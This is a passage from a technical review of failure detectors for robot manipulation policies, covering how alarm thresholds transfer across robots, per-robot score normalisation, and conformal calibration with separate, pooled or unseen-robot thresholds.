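| BridgeDataV2-Fail | WidowX | Household scenes | 0.79 | 0.85 |
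| ArmnetBench | SO-101 | Stacking, insertion, clipping and folding | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Guardian's two best results came from UR5-Fail and BridgeDataV2-Fail, which its developers released with it. On the other 11 sources it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model they built it from. Four other specialised detectors also did worse overall than the models they were built from, though one did so by a negligible amount. A detector's good result on its own data is therefore weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

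The specialised model RoboFAC-7B had a high published accuracy despite raising many false alarms. Its developers reported 81% accuracy on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labelled all 30 failures correctly, but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, a false alarm rate of 93%. Such a detector would lose most of its apparent accuracy on a robot that usually succeeds, even if it behaved as before.

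Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that results depend more on the visual evidence a task requires than on the robot or the type of task. Models did well when seeing which object had moved was enough to tell the outcome, but poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. No model exceeded 0.60 on REASSEMBLE. Gemini scored 0.60, 0.72 and 0.89 on three sources that all used Franka arms, so the robot can't be the main cause of that spread.

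The three sources also differ in their cameras, their labels and how the failures came about. Of PhAIL's 67 failures, 61 were attempts that ran out of time, which may be easier to recognise than a part that stops just short of its slot. PhAIL has only 13 successes, so each one a model misjudges lowers its balanced accuracy by almost four points.

The direct evidence that the robot matters little comes from an informal inspection by Navasardyan and colleagues of a small share of the errors, mostly from one model. They found no link between the errors and the robot, but they say that nothing in the inspection is statistically supported. Every source shows an arm with a two-fingered gripper working at a table, so the result may not extend to humanoids or to hands with several fingers.

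A more controlled experiment supports their point about visual evidence. Gemini first chose the part of the image that would show whether the attempt had worked, then judged the same recordings again with the fixed camera views cropped to that area. Its average rose from 0.77 to 0.80, and its score on one simulated source rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Cropping corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong. The robots were the same, so the field of view alone can change a camera-based detector's results by as much as many of the differences between sources.

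### Mistaking the task for the robot

A detector can also learn the wrong characteristics of a robot when an experiment changes several things at once. In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) trained a small network to identify which of two simulated robots had produced a successful action chunk. They used it to steer π0 towards commands that suit a new robot, but its errors are also relevant to failure detection.

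Han and Niranjani compared two Panda arms that were identical, including their cameras, except that one carried out its commands 0.2 seconds late. They trained a classifier to tell which arm a chunk came from, so AUROC here measures how well it separated the two arms, not failures from successes. When trained on a single task, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.998 on that task but only 0.65 on other tasks. Training it on four tasks raised its AUROC on other tasks to between 0.91 and 0.92.

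Much of what the first classifier had learned was therefore specific to its one task. Han and Niranjani didn't measure which features it used, but they point out that the chunks reveal the hand's position. If the delayed arm passes through slightly different places during one task, a classifier can learn those places instead of the delay. A failure detector trained on a few tasks could make the same mistake. For example, it could treat a position where one robot often dropped things as a sign of failure on every robot.

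A simple classifier separated a KUKA arm from a Sawyer arm with an AUROC of 0.99, but the two arms may differ in pose as well as in movement, so the score may not reflect movement alone.

Han and Niranjani also used the KUKA arm's classifier to steer π0 on a Kinova arm. The success rate fell from 70% without steering to 58.5%, while a classifier trained for the Kinova arm raised it to 85%. The steering was also stronger with the KUKA classifier, so they don't attribute the drop to the change of arm.

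In another of their comparisons, π0 succeeded in 36% of trial episodes on a KUKA arm whose wrist motors had a quarter of their normal strength. With a normal wrist, the same arm succeeded in 88% of episodes from the same starting positions. The switch from the Panda to the KUKA arm therefore doesn't explain most of the failures with the weakened wrist.

### A test that would isolate the robot

A clean test of a carried-over threshold would work like that wrist comparison. The engineer would calibrate the detector on a source robot, then freeze everything that affects the alarm, including the means and standard deviations of the detector's inputs, any grid cells and the smoothing. The engineer would then change one property of the robot at a time, keeping the policy, tasks, starting positions and cameras the same.

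| What changes | What stays the same | Likely cause of any extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Chance, or a poor calibration set |
| Controller stiffness or delay | Arm, cameras and command format | The way the robot moves |
| Control rate | Arm, cameras and speed of movement | Timing |
| Colour or shape of the arm's covers | Motors, controller and cameras | Appearance |
| The whole arm | Tasks, policy and camera positions | Movement and appearance together |

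The run with no change is essential because, without new rollouts on the source robot, an engineer could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new robot. In Han and Niranjani's simulator, two runs with the same scenes, policy and random seed agreed on the outcome in only 68% to 80% of episodes. The run with a whole new arm is also necessary, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause false alarms together.

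The results need to include the false alarm rate among successful rollouts and the miss rate among failed ones, each with its number of rollouts. If five out of 100 successful rollouts set off an alarm, the 95% interval for the true rate is 2% to 11%. With one alarm in 20, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval runs from almost zero to 25%.

Han and Niranjani's modified robots would suit such a test. On a Panda arm with half the normal stiffness and a 0.3-second delay, π0 succeeded in 146 of 200 episodes. Those successes would be enough to estimate a 5% false alarm rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and the 54 failures would be enough to estimate a 20% miss rate to within about 11 points.

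The time limit affects which rollouts count as successes. With half the normal stiffness and a delay of 0.2 seconds, π0 succeeded in 73.5% of episodes when the limit was 280 steps and in 94.5% when it was 560. Every failure at the shorter limit was a timeout. About a fifth of the episodes would therefore count toward either the detector's false-alarm rate or its missed-failure rate, depending only on the limit. Setting the limit long enough for the slowest robot avoids most of this.

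When every robot uses the same policy, a new robot may succeed only from the easiest starting positions. Its successful rollouts may then have unusually low scores, which would hide a problem with the threshold. Comparing successes from the same starting positions on both robots reduces this bias. Finetuning the policy for each robot would raise the success rate, but the comparison would then change both the policy and the robot. Finetuned policies are still worth testing separately, because engineers usually finetune a policy before they deploy it on a new robot.

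The engineer can use the same rollouts to check whether recalibration is enough. They set a new threshold using some of the target robot's successes, then measure the rates of false alarms and missed failures on the remaining rollouts. If false alarms return to the intended rate but the detector misses many more failures than it did on the source robot, the score itself needs to be improved.

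## Normalising scores for each robot

An engineer can rescale each robot's scores using statistics from that robot, then apply one common threshold to all the robots. This per-robot normalisation restores the intended false alarm rate if the robots' scores in successful rollouts differ only in their average and spread. If they differ in other ways, the rate can stay several times too high. No robot study appears to have compared raw and normalised scores under a common threshold. The evidence comes from arithmetic, related robot experiments and research on detecting faulty machines by their sound.

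### Four ways to rescale a score

With a constant threshold, only a rollout's highest score, x, decides whether the alarm goes off. Each of these methods replaces x with a value meant to be comparable across robots:

| Method | Rescaled score | Data needed from the target robot | What must match across robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | x / cᵖ | None beyond its documentation | Everything except the units |
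| Motion scale | x / mᵖ | Recordings of ordinary movement | Scores relative to the size of movements |
| Standardising | (x − μ) / σ | Successful rollouts | The shape of the score distribution |
| Rank | k / (n + 1) | At least 19 successful rollouts for a 5% false alarm rate | Nothing |

For unit conversion, c is the factor between the two robots' units, and the score scales as c^p. Action chunk magnitude has p = 1 and temporal consistency error (TCE) has p = 2. An entropy score needs a subtraction instead of a rescaling. Unit conversion is exact and adds no overhead, but it corrects only for the difference in units.

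The motion scale m is a typical size of movement on the robot, such as the median distance the hand travels per step. Scaling by m assumes that a policy's normal disagreements grow in proportion to its movements. If robot B moves five times as far per step as robot A, the engineer divides B's TCE by 5², or 25. But if B's policy normally revises its plans by 20% of each movement and A's by 5%, B's rescaled TCE is still 16 times A's. Action chunk consistency also divides by a range of motion, but takes that range from the current plan, so its divisor changes during the rollout.

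Standardising a score x subtracts μ, the mean of the highest scores from each of the robot's successful rollouts, and divides the result by σ, their standard deviation. The rank method compares x with the highest score from each of n successful rollouts on the same robot, and k is the number of those scores below x.

### When standardising works

Suppose that the highest score in a successful rollout on robot r is

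x = μ_r + σ_r·Z,

where σ_r is positive and the random quantity Z has the same distribution on every robot. Subtracting μ_r and dividing by σ_r leaves Z. For any cutoff q, the false alarm rate is therefore

P(x > μ_r + q·σ_r) = P(Z > q),

which doesn't depend on the robot. If q gives a false alarm rate of α on one robot, it does so on all of them. Z doesn't have to be normally distributed, because the engineer can find q by ranking the standardised scores of a source robot with plenty of data.

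Robots A and B from the earlier example meet this condition because the maximum scores of their successful rollouts are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5 for A, and a mean of 6 and standard deviation of 2 for B. A cutoff of 1.645 on the standardised score corresponds to a raw score of 2.82 on A and 9.29 on B. This cutoff gives a false alarm rate of 5% on both robots, whereas applying A's raw threshold to B gave 94%.

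Dividing by a scale without subtracting a mean solves only part of the problem. B's average score is three times A's. If B's motion scale is also three times A's and the engineer divides B's scores by 3, the threshold becomes 8.47 in B's raw units and the false alarm rate is 11%. Some error remains because B's standard deviation is four times A's.

The mean and standard deviation should describe the highest score in each rollout, not all the individual scores. If two robots' individual scores have the same distribution but one robot produces twice as many per rollout, that robot will raise false alarms in more rollouts. Standardising with the mean and standard deviation of the individual scores doesn't fix this, because they are the same for both robots. Using those of the maxima removes nearly all the extra false alarms if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

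The time-varying band in FAIL-Detect also standardises scores, separately at each moment of the rollout. Xu and colleagues tried such a band with STAC, which normally has a constant threshold, on four simulated tasks with and without a camera bump. Average detection time fell in all eight settings, but weighted accuracy, which combines detected failures with successes that raised no alarm, rose in five and fell in three. It doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 on the nut-and-peg task under normal conditions, but fell from 0.72 to 0.46 on passing a hammer between two arms after a camera bump. Adjusting for the usual score at each moment can make an alarm less accurate even on one robot.

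### When the scores have different shapes

Two robots' scores can have the same mean and standard deviation after standardising and still have different chances of being very high. Suppose A's standardised scores are normal, while B's follow an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Very high scores are then more common for B than for A. The chance that B's score exceeds a cutoff q (for q above −1) is e^(−(q + 1)).

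| Intended false alarm rate | Cutoff from A | False alarm rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 10.2% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 7.1% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.7% |

The error is negligible at 10%, but at 0.1% the actual rate is 17 times the intended one. An engineer who checked only the 10% threshold would wrongly conclude that the normalisation worked at stricter thresholds.

Such differences could easily arise. If one robot sometimes drops an object, picks it up again and succeeds, its successful rollouts may include a small group with very high scores. Scores with an upper limit cause the opposite problem. Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1, and its maxima in successful rollouts have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The standardised cutoff of 1.645 then corresponds to a raw score of 1.09, so the alarm can never go off.

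*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares a threshold that assumes normally distributed scores with conformal thresholds. Its detector, FIDeL, scores how far each patch of a camera image is from stored demonstrations. The first threshold uses the mean and variance of the calibration scores at each timestep. The conformal thresholds use the ranked deviations of whole demonstrations, either over time alone or over both time and image patches.

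The conformal thresholds generally did better than those that assumed Gaussian scores. With logpZO, the observation score from FAIL-Detect, the Gaussian assumption led to too many alarms on normal frames. On some tasks where the scores were closer to Gaussian, it matched or beat the conformal threshold based on time alone. This supports the view that the shape of the score distribution matters, but the Gaussian fit also set a separate limit at each timestep, which would cause extra alarms even if the scores were perfectly Gaussian.

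Theory also suggests that the shape of logpZO's distribution doesn't fully explain frequent false alarms. In Xu and colleagues' nut-and-peg task, the score sums the squares of 274 noise values. If these values were independent and normally distributed, as the method is designed to make them, their sum would also be close to normal, and a 5% threshold based on its mean and variance would flag 5.5% of normal observations. Frequent false alarms would therefore have to come from real scores that don't follow this distribution, from poorly estimated means and variances, or from the separate limits.

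### Too few rollouts

Standardising also relies on estimates of the mean and standard deviation. With ten successful rollouts, the standard error of the mean is σ/√10, or 0.32σ. If the estimated mean for robot B is one standard error too low, the threshold is 8.66 instead of 9.29, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.2%. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the rate falls to 2.5%, but failures are harder to detect. With 100 rollouts, errors of one standard error give false alarm rates of 6.1% and 4.0%, respectively.

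The standard deviation is uncertain too. With ten rollouts from a normal distribution, its typical error is about 23%. An underestimate of that size would by itself raise the false alarm rate to roughly 10%, and an overestimate would lower it to roughly 2%. Over many sets of ten rollouts, errors in the mean and standard deviation raise the average false alarm rate at a cutoff of 1.645 from the intended 5% to 7.6%. A cutoff of 1.92 would bring the average back to 5%, but only for normally distributed scores.

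An engineer with only ten rollouts may still choose standardising over a conformal threshold, because a conformal threshold set from ten rollouts can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%. Standardising gives a 5% threshold by assuming that the target robot's scores have the same distribution shape as the source robot's. The ten rollouts provide almost no evidence about whether this assumption holds at the 5% level, since only one successful rollout in 20 should score that high.

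Xu and colleagues had similarly small samples on real robots. They set each band using 14 to 30 successful rollouts, and in two settings they estimated the mean curve from only four of them. Their method is less sensitive to errors in the mean curve because a separate group of rollouts determines the width of the band. If the mean curve is too low, the deviations in the second group are larger and the band becomes wider. A poor estimate can make failures harder to detect, but the limit on false alarms still holds for exchangeable rollouts. Combining a target robot's estimated mean with a source robot's cutoff does not guarantee this limit.

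### Failures among the reference rollouts

Contamination is a danger when nobody checks which reference rollouts succeeded. Failed rollouts usually have higher scores, so including them raises both the mean and the standard deviation. On robot B, failed rollouts have a mean maximum score of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. If the engineer standardises with a mixture of successes and failures and keeps the cutoff at 1.645, detection gets much worse:

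| Failures among the reference rollouts | Threshold in B's raw units | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.29 | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 11.94 | 0.1% | 85% |
| 20% | 13.81 | below 0.01% | 54% |
| 30% | 15.27 | below 0.01% | 26% |

The falling false alarm rate could make the detector look better even though it is missing more failures. Detection is worst on the robots that fail most often, where an alarm would be most useful.

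The engineer can reduce the effect of outliers by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution. With 20% failures, this gives a threshold of 11.2, and the detector finds 92% of failures instead of 54%.

Xu and colleagues reduce the influence of outliers in one version of their band. When they calculate how much scores vary at each moment, they leave out a share α of the rollouts, choosing those that deviate most from the mean curve. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 rollouts, they leave out none, so the method doesn't protect against outliers in small samples, where a single outlier matters most.

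### Ranks give each robot its own threshold

Rank normalisation avoids any assumption about shape. The rescaled score is k/(n + 1), and the common rule is to raise an alarm when it reaches 1 − α. This is the same as requiring

k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α).

Since k is a whole number, the alarm goes off when x exceeds at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the robot's reference scores. This is the same rule as a conformal threshold set on the target robot. With ten rollouts and α = 0.05, the rescaled score can't exceed 10/11 (about 0.91), so it never reaches the 0.95 needed to trigger the alarm.

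This calculation doesn't use the source robot's scores. With a common threshold of 0.95, the engineer is still in effect setting a separate threshold for each robot, and needs just as many successful rollouts to do it. But the number means the same thing on every robot, which makes alarms from different robots easier to compare on one display.

Ranks can also put different kinds of score on one scale. Seligmann and colleagues used them to combine their feature distance with their action consistency score. This let them measure how well the two scores together ranked rollouts without choosing a threshold for either. They still set a separate threshold on each raw score for the alarm.

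### Statistics from cheaper data

Normalisation saves much robot time only if its statistics come from a source that is easier to obtain than successful rollouts of the policy. Known units are the easiest. Engineers often already have some demonstrations from finetuning the policy on the new robot, and a robot in service steadily produces unlabelled runs.

Demonstrations may not resemble the policy's own rollouts. A person usually records them by remote control and may pause, move at a different speed or correct a mistake more smoothly than the policy would. The recorded commands also lack the unexecuted parts of action chunks, so an engineer can't calculate TCE from them directly. Running the policy on the recorded images would produce those chunks, but the policy has usually trained on the same images, so its plans may be unusually consistent. A threshold based on those plans would then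 be too low.

FAIL-Detect and the feature distance in VLA-FAIL use demonstrations to build the score but not to set the threshold, whereas FIDeL uses them for both. Most of FIDeL's test data are also teleoperated, but in a soldering task Rolland and colleagues applied the detector to rollouts of a learned policy, ACT. They didn't compare this with thresholds set on ACT's own rollouts, so it is unknown how much detection suffers when the threshold is set on demonstrations.

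A common threshold works even when the demonstrations differ from the rollouts, as long as the difference is the same on each robot, measured in standard deviations of the demonstrations. Suppose the highest scores in A's demonstrations have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A's usual 5% threshold of 2.82 is then 2.645 standard deviations above the demonstrations' mean. If B's demonstrations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the same cutoff is 9.29 on B, where the false alarm rate is also 5%.

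If B's operator works more smoothly, so that the demonstrations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the cutoff corresponds to 6.97. The false alarm rate on B is then 31%, although B's policy behaves as before. The engineer needs some successful rollouts on the target to find out whether the difference is the same on both robots.

Unlabelled runs do reflect the policy's behaviour, but they include failures. If the engineer knows the failure rate and failures nearly always score higher than successes, they can adjust the percentile to allow for the failures. With 20% failures, the 95th percentile of the successes is about the 76th percentile of all runs, because 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Using the 76th percentile gives almost the correct threshold on robot B.

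The method is sensitive to errors in the assumed failure rate. If only 10% of B's runs fail, the 76th percentile gives a false alarm rate of about 16%. If 30% fail, the detector misses about a fifth of the failures. The method also works poorly when many failures have normal scores. Checking each run's outcome may be worth the effort, since watching 20 recordings is usually much less work than producing 20 new rollouts.

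### Equal false alarm rates can hide unequal miss rates

Successful rollouts determine the false alarm rate, but the miss rate also depends on the scores of failed rollouts. On robots A and B, failures average four standard deviations above successes, so the standardised threshold detects 99% of them on both. If B's failures averaged 10 instead of 14, the threshold of 9.29 would still give 5% false alarms but would detect only 64% of failures. Lowering the threshold to detect 99% of failures would raise the false alarm rate to 64%.

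Normalisation can't remove this conflict because none of the four methods reverses the order of two score values from the same robot. A score with a low AUROC on that robot will still rank its failures poorly after normalisation.

Normalising scores for each robot can still raise AUROC when the test set mixes rollouts from several robots. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of successes and failures from robots A and B in the original example. AUROC is 0.998 on each robot, but only 0.79 when their raw scores are pooled, because most successes on B score higher than failures on A. Standardising each robot's scores raises the pooled AUROC to 0.998 without improving detection on either robot. If a study reports only the pooled AUROC, the gain from normalisation could therefore look like the result of a better detector.

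A network can learn a similar adjustment if its input includes where a score came from. Huang and colleagues gave ActProbe a description of the task partly so that it would learn task-specific thresholds. AUROC over the first quarter of the rollout was higher with the description than without it in all five task categories. The difference was largest for coffee-making tasks (0.82 with the description and 0.63 without) and negligible for closing tasks. A description of the robot might help in the same way, but the network would need to train on successful and failed rollouts from many robots.

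### Evidence from machine sounds

Researchers have tested score normalisation more directly on machine sounds. In one task of the annual DCASE challenge, a detector must recognise faulty machines from short recordings. For each type of machine, it has 990 normal recordings made under one set of operating and recording conditions (the source domain) and only ten made under different conditions (the target domain). It must use a single threshold for both domains, without knowing which one a new recording comes from.

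*Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem much like that of robots A and B. Many detectors score a recording by how far its neural network features are from those of the nearest normal recording. The network learns mostly from the source domain and places those recordings close together, while normal recordings from the target domain are usually further apart. A normal target recording can therefore get a higher score than a faulty source recording.

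One remedy is to standardise each domain's scores separately. *Deep Generic Representations for Domain-Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2024) calculates a recording's distance from each domain's normal recordings, standardises each distance with that domain's mean and standard deviation, and keeps the smaller result. An engineer usually knows which robot produced a score, so they would need only the calculation for that robot.

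Wilkinghoff and colleagues instead divide a new recording's distance to each reference recording by the distance between that reference and its own nearest neighbours. A new recording that is 0.3 from a reference scores 3 if the reference's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, but 1 if the neighbour is 0.3 away. The method takes the lowest score across all references and doesn't need to know which domain each reference came from. In tests on five datasets, it did slightly better than existing ways of normalising scores, including standardising by domain. A robot detector that measures distances to stored observations could use the same calculation, although nobody seems to have tried it.

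The most detailed evidence is less encouraging. Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, replaced each score with a mixture of its rank in its own domain and its rank among all the recordings:

mixed rank = (n × own rank + m × pooled rank) / (n + m),

where n is the number of normal recordings from the domain and m controls the weight of the pooled rank. Suppose a score is in the middle of the ten target recordings but higher than 98% of all the recordings. The mixed rank is 0.50 with m = 0 and 0.74 with m = 10. When the domain of a recording is unknown, the method estimates it from the nearest normal recordings.

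This calibration roughly halved the difference between the two domains' false alarm rates. With raw scores, AUROC averaged 13.8 percentage points higher in the source domain than in the target domain, and with m = 0 it averaged 1.2 points lower. But the average size of the gap for individual machine types fell only from 15.1 to 14.0 points. Some machine types still had a much higher AUROC in the source domain and others had a much higher one in the target domain, so the gaps cancelled out in the overall average. A fleet of robots could likewise have a 5% false alarm rate overall while some robots had much higher rates.

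The effect also depended on the machines, so success on one group was a poor guide to success on another. The challenge's official score combines AUROC in both domains with detection at low false alarm rates. Giving more weight to a domain's own ranks improved this score on the eight evaluation machine types but tended to lower it on the seven development types. Local-density normalisation scored 61.0 out of 100 on the evaluation types, among the better results, but 56.5 on the development types, below the 58.7 for raw scores.

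With only ten recordings, the method has to extrapolate beyond the highest normal score to set thresholds for false alarm rates below about 9%. Ten recordings are also too few to check whether normalisation has worked. Mkrtchian measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of normal scores in the two domains, using five held-out target recordings at a time. With so few recordings, the gap would average about 0.36 even if the distributions were identical. The observed averages were 0.49 to 0.72, so a large part of each could be due to chance.

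These results come from sound detection, where each recording gets one score instead of a long series. That avoids the problems of control rate and rollout length, so normalising robot scores may well be harder.

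## Separate, pooled and unseen-robot thresholds

Conformal calibration, not score normalisation, guarantees a false alarm rate, and the guarantee depends on which robots produced the calibration rollouts. An engineer can set a separate threshold for each robot, pool rollouts from several robots to set one threshold for all of them, or try to set a threshold for a robot with no rollouts yet.

| Threshold | Rate that stays at or below α | Needed for α = 0.1 | Needed for α = 0.05 |
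|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each robot | That robot's own false alarm rate | 9 successful rollouts from the robot | 19 successful rollouts from the robot |
| Pooled over several robots | The average rate across the mix of robots | 9 successful rollouts from the mix | 19 successful rollouts from the mix |
| For a robot never seen | The average rate over a population of robots | Successful rollouts from 9 robots | Successful rollouts from 19 robots |

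### A separate threshold for each robot

If each robot has its own threshold, exchangeability only has to hold among that robot's rollouts, so differences between robots in units, control rate or cameras don't matter. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes it as dividing the observations into groups and assuming exchangeability only within each group.

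The minimum numbers in the table follow from requiring 1/(n + 1) to be at most α. With 9 or 19 rollouts, the threshold is the highest score among them. A robot that succeeds in half its attempts needs about 38 attempts to produce 19 successes.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. The true false alarm rate therefore varies from one set to another.

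The distribution of those rates has an exact form if the scores are independent and continuous. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that the share of future scores at or below the k-th smallest of n calibration scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 20 rollouts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, so the false alarm rate, which is the share of future scores above the threshold, follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 19. Its mean is 9.5%, but 39% of calibration sets give a rate above 10%.

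| Successful rollouts, for α = 0.1 | Average false alarm rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance that the rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.0% | 0.6% to 28% | 13% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.8% to 22% | 7% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 5.5% to 15% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 7.9% to 12% | almost zero |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the realised rate as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving its standard deviation takes about four times as many rollouts.

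This matters more when an engineer calibrates many robots. If ten robots each have a threshold set from their own 20 rollouts, on average four will have a true false alarm rate above 10%, and there is about an even chance that at least one will have a rate above 20%. The average across the fleet can still be close to 9.5%.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual guarantee is not very informative when the calibration set is small, and proposes one that covers a single calibrated predictor. A simple way to get such a guarantee is to collect more rollouts and still use the highest score as the threshold. With n successful rollouts, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds a limit α is then (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 90% confident that the rate is at most 10%, an engineer needs 22 successful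 rollouts instead of 9. For a limit of 5%, the number rises from 19 to 45. The extra rollouts tend to raise the threshold. With 22 rollouts the false alarm rate averages 4.3%, so the detector misses more failures than it would with a threshold that brought the rate closer to 10%.

A separate threshold for each robot still pools that robot's tasks. If the robot stacks blocks in most of its calibration rollouts and opens drawers in a few, the guarantee covers the average rate over that mix, and the rate on drawers alone can be much higher.

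### Per-robot thresholds in AtVLA

*Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each embodiment. In its system, AtVLA, the threshold triggers a closer look at the image when the plans of the VLA π0 are uncertain, rather than a failure alarm. At each replanning step, the policy samples four action chunks. AtVLA measures how much they disagree about the hand's movement by averaging the standard deviations along each axis for the commands that the robot will execute before the next query. If the average exceeds the threshold, the system crops the relevant part of the image, processes it at higher resolution and generates a new chunk.

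Cui and colleagues use separate thresholds because, they say, the scale of the uncertainty depends on how the software normalises a robot's actions and on its control interface. The Google Robot and the Franka arm therefore have different thresholds, while the four LIBERO task suites share one. This choice is consistent with the arithmetic of action units, but they report no test of a threshold shared across robots, so their results don't show how badly one would have performed.

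The calibration also has a different aim. Cui and colleagues start from the 70th percentile of uncertainty on held-out demonstrations, so that about 30% of replanning steps trigger a closer look. They then adjust the threshold according to how much cropping improves the predicted actions. The 30% is meant to limit computing time. In a rollout with 50 replanning steps, the system would look again about 15 times, so the same threshold would be useless as a failure alarm. An unnecessary second look only uses some extra computation, whereas an unnecessary failure alarm may stop the robot.

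A low alarm rate per step can still mean frequent alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, set a monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of individual scores from undisturbed simulated episodes. In those same episodes, warnings from their best monitor were active for only 2.6% of steps, but the monitor issued an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in the main experiment. Even so, a threshold that limits the share of steps that exceed it does not guarantee a limit on the share of successful rollouts with an alarm.

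### A pooled threshold controls only the average

Pooling calibration rollouts from several robots means each robot has to supply fewer. If a new rollout comes from the same mix of robots as the calibration set, the conformal guarantee holds for the mix as a whole, but error rates can differ widely between individual robots.

In the earlier example, successful rollouts have average maximum scores of 2 on robot A and 6 on robot B. If each robot contributes half of a large calibration set, nearly all of the highest 5% of pooled scores come from B, because A's successes almost never score above 4. The pooled threshold is therefore B's own 10% threshold, 6 + 1.28 × 2 = 8.56. It gives false alarms on almost none of A's successful rollouts and on 10% of B's.

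The average is exactly 5%, as promised, but the detector no longer works on A. Failed rollouts on A have maximum scores of around 4, far below the threshold. Changing the shares changes which robot suffers:

| Share of successful rollouts from A | Pooled 5% threshold | False alarms on A | Failures detected on A | False alarms on B | Failures detected on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.56 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 99.7% |
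| 90% | 6.00 | 0% | almost 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 3.30 | 0.5% | 92% | 91% | 100% |

If a robot accounts for a share w of the successful rollouts, a threshold that keeps the pooled false alarm rate at or below α allows that robot's own rate to be as high as α/w. With ten robots in equal shares and α = 0.05, one robot could have a rate of 50% if the other nine had no false alarms. A robot that accounts for 5% or less of those rollouts has no protection, because it could raise an alarm in every one of its successful rollouts without pushing the pooled rate above 5%.

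The guarantee also depends on the mix of robots staying the same. Suppose an engineer calibrates when 90% of the successful rollouts come from A, and B later takes on half of the work. The average false alarm rate rises from 5% to 25%, although neither robot has changed.

### A robot that has never run

A conformal guarantee for a robot with no rollouts needs an assumption about how that robot relates to the old ones. The usual assumption is that all the robots are random draws from a common population. The data are then sampled in two stages, first a robot with its own distribution of scores, and then rollouts from that robot.

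Rollouts from the same robot resemble each other more than rollouts from different robots do, so they aren't exchangeable with a new robot's rollouts. A thousand rollouts from robot A give a very precise estimate of how A's scores vary, but little information about robot B's. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) separates two tasks for grouped data: predicting a new observation from a known group, and predicting one from a new group. A separate threshold for each robot solves the first task, while predicting scores for a robot that has never run is an example of the second.

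Dunn and colleagues' simplest valid method for a new group is to pick one observation at random from each known group. With one successful rollout from each robot, the counting argument for a single robot applies, with robots in place of rollouts. The method then needs at least 9 robots for α = 0.1 and 19 for α = 0.05. Dunn and colleagues give a higher minimum, 2/α − 1, because their prediction sets have both a lower and an upper limit, while a failure alarm needs only an upper one.

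Using one rollout per robot discards most of the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a method that uses all of it, hierarchical conformal prediction. Each of the K robots receives a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its rollouts. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new robot, whose unknown scores are treated as infinitely high. The engineer then adds up the weights from the lowest score to the highest and sets the threshold at the first score where the total reaches 1 − α.

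The finite scores have a total weight of K/(K + 1). If that is less than 1 − α, no finite threshold exists. More rollouts per robot don't help, because they only divide the same weight among more scores. Five robots with a thousand successful rollouts each have a total finite weight of 5/6, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 16.7% on a sixth robot.

With nine robots and α = 0.1, the finite weights add up to exactly 0.9, and the threshold is the highest score from any successful rollout on any robot. If each robot supplied 100 rollouts, that is the highest of 900 scores, and a single odd rollout could raise the threshold permanently. With 20 robots, the threshold is the 94.5th percentile of the scores, with each robot counting equally. Extra rollouts make that percentile more precise, so they help somewhat once there are enough robots.

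Lee and colleagues compared the method with three methods from Dunn and colleagues in a simulated prediction task with a permitted error rate of 20%. They used either 10 calibration groups with two observations each or 50 groups with five each.

| Method | Error rate, 10 groups | Error rate, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Average of the groups' distributions, with no weight set aside for the new group | 23.4% | 20.5% |
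| One observation per group | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Separate limits within and between groups | 10.6% | 3.7% |

With ten groups, leaving out the new group's weight raised the error rate above the limit. Including it kept the rate within the limit but made the prediction intervals 24% wider, which for a failure detector would mean a higher threshold and more missed failures. With 50 groups, the intervals were only 4% wider. Picking one observation per group gave an average error close to the target, but the results varied more between repetitions because the method discards most of the data.

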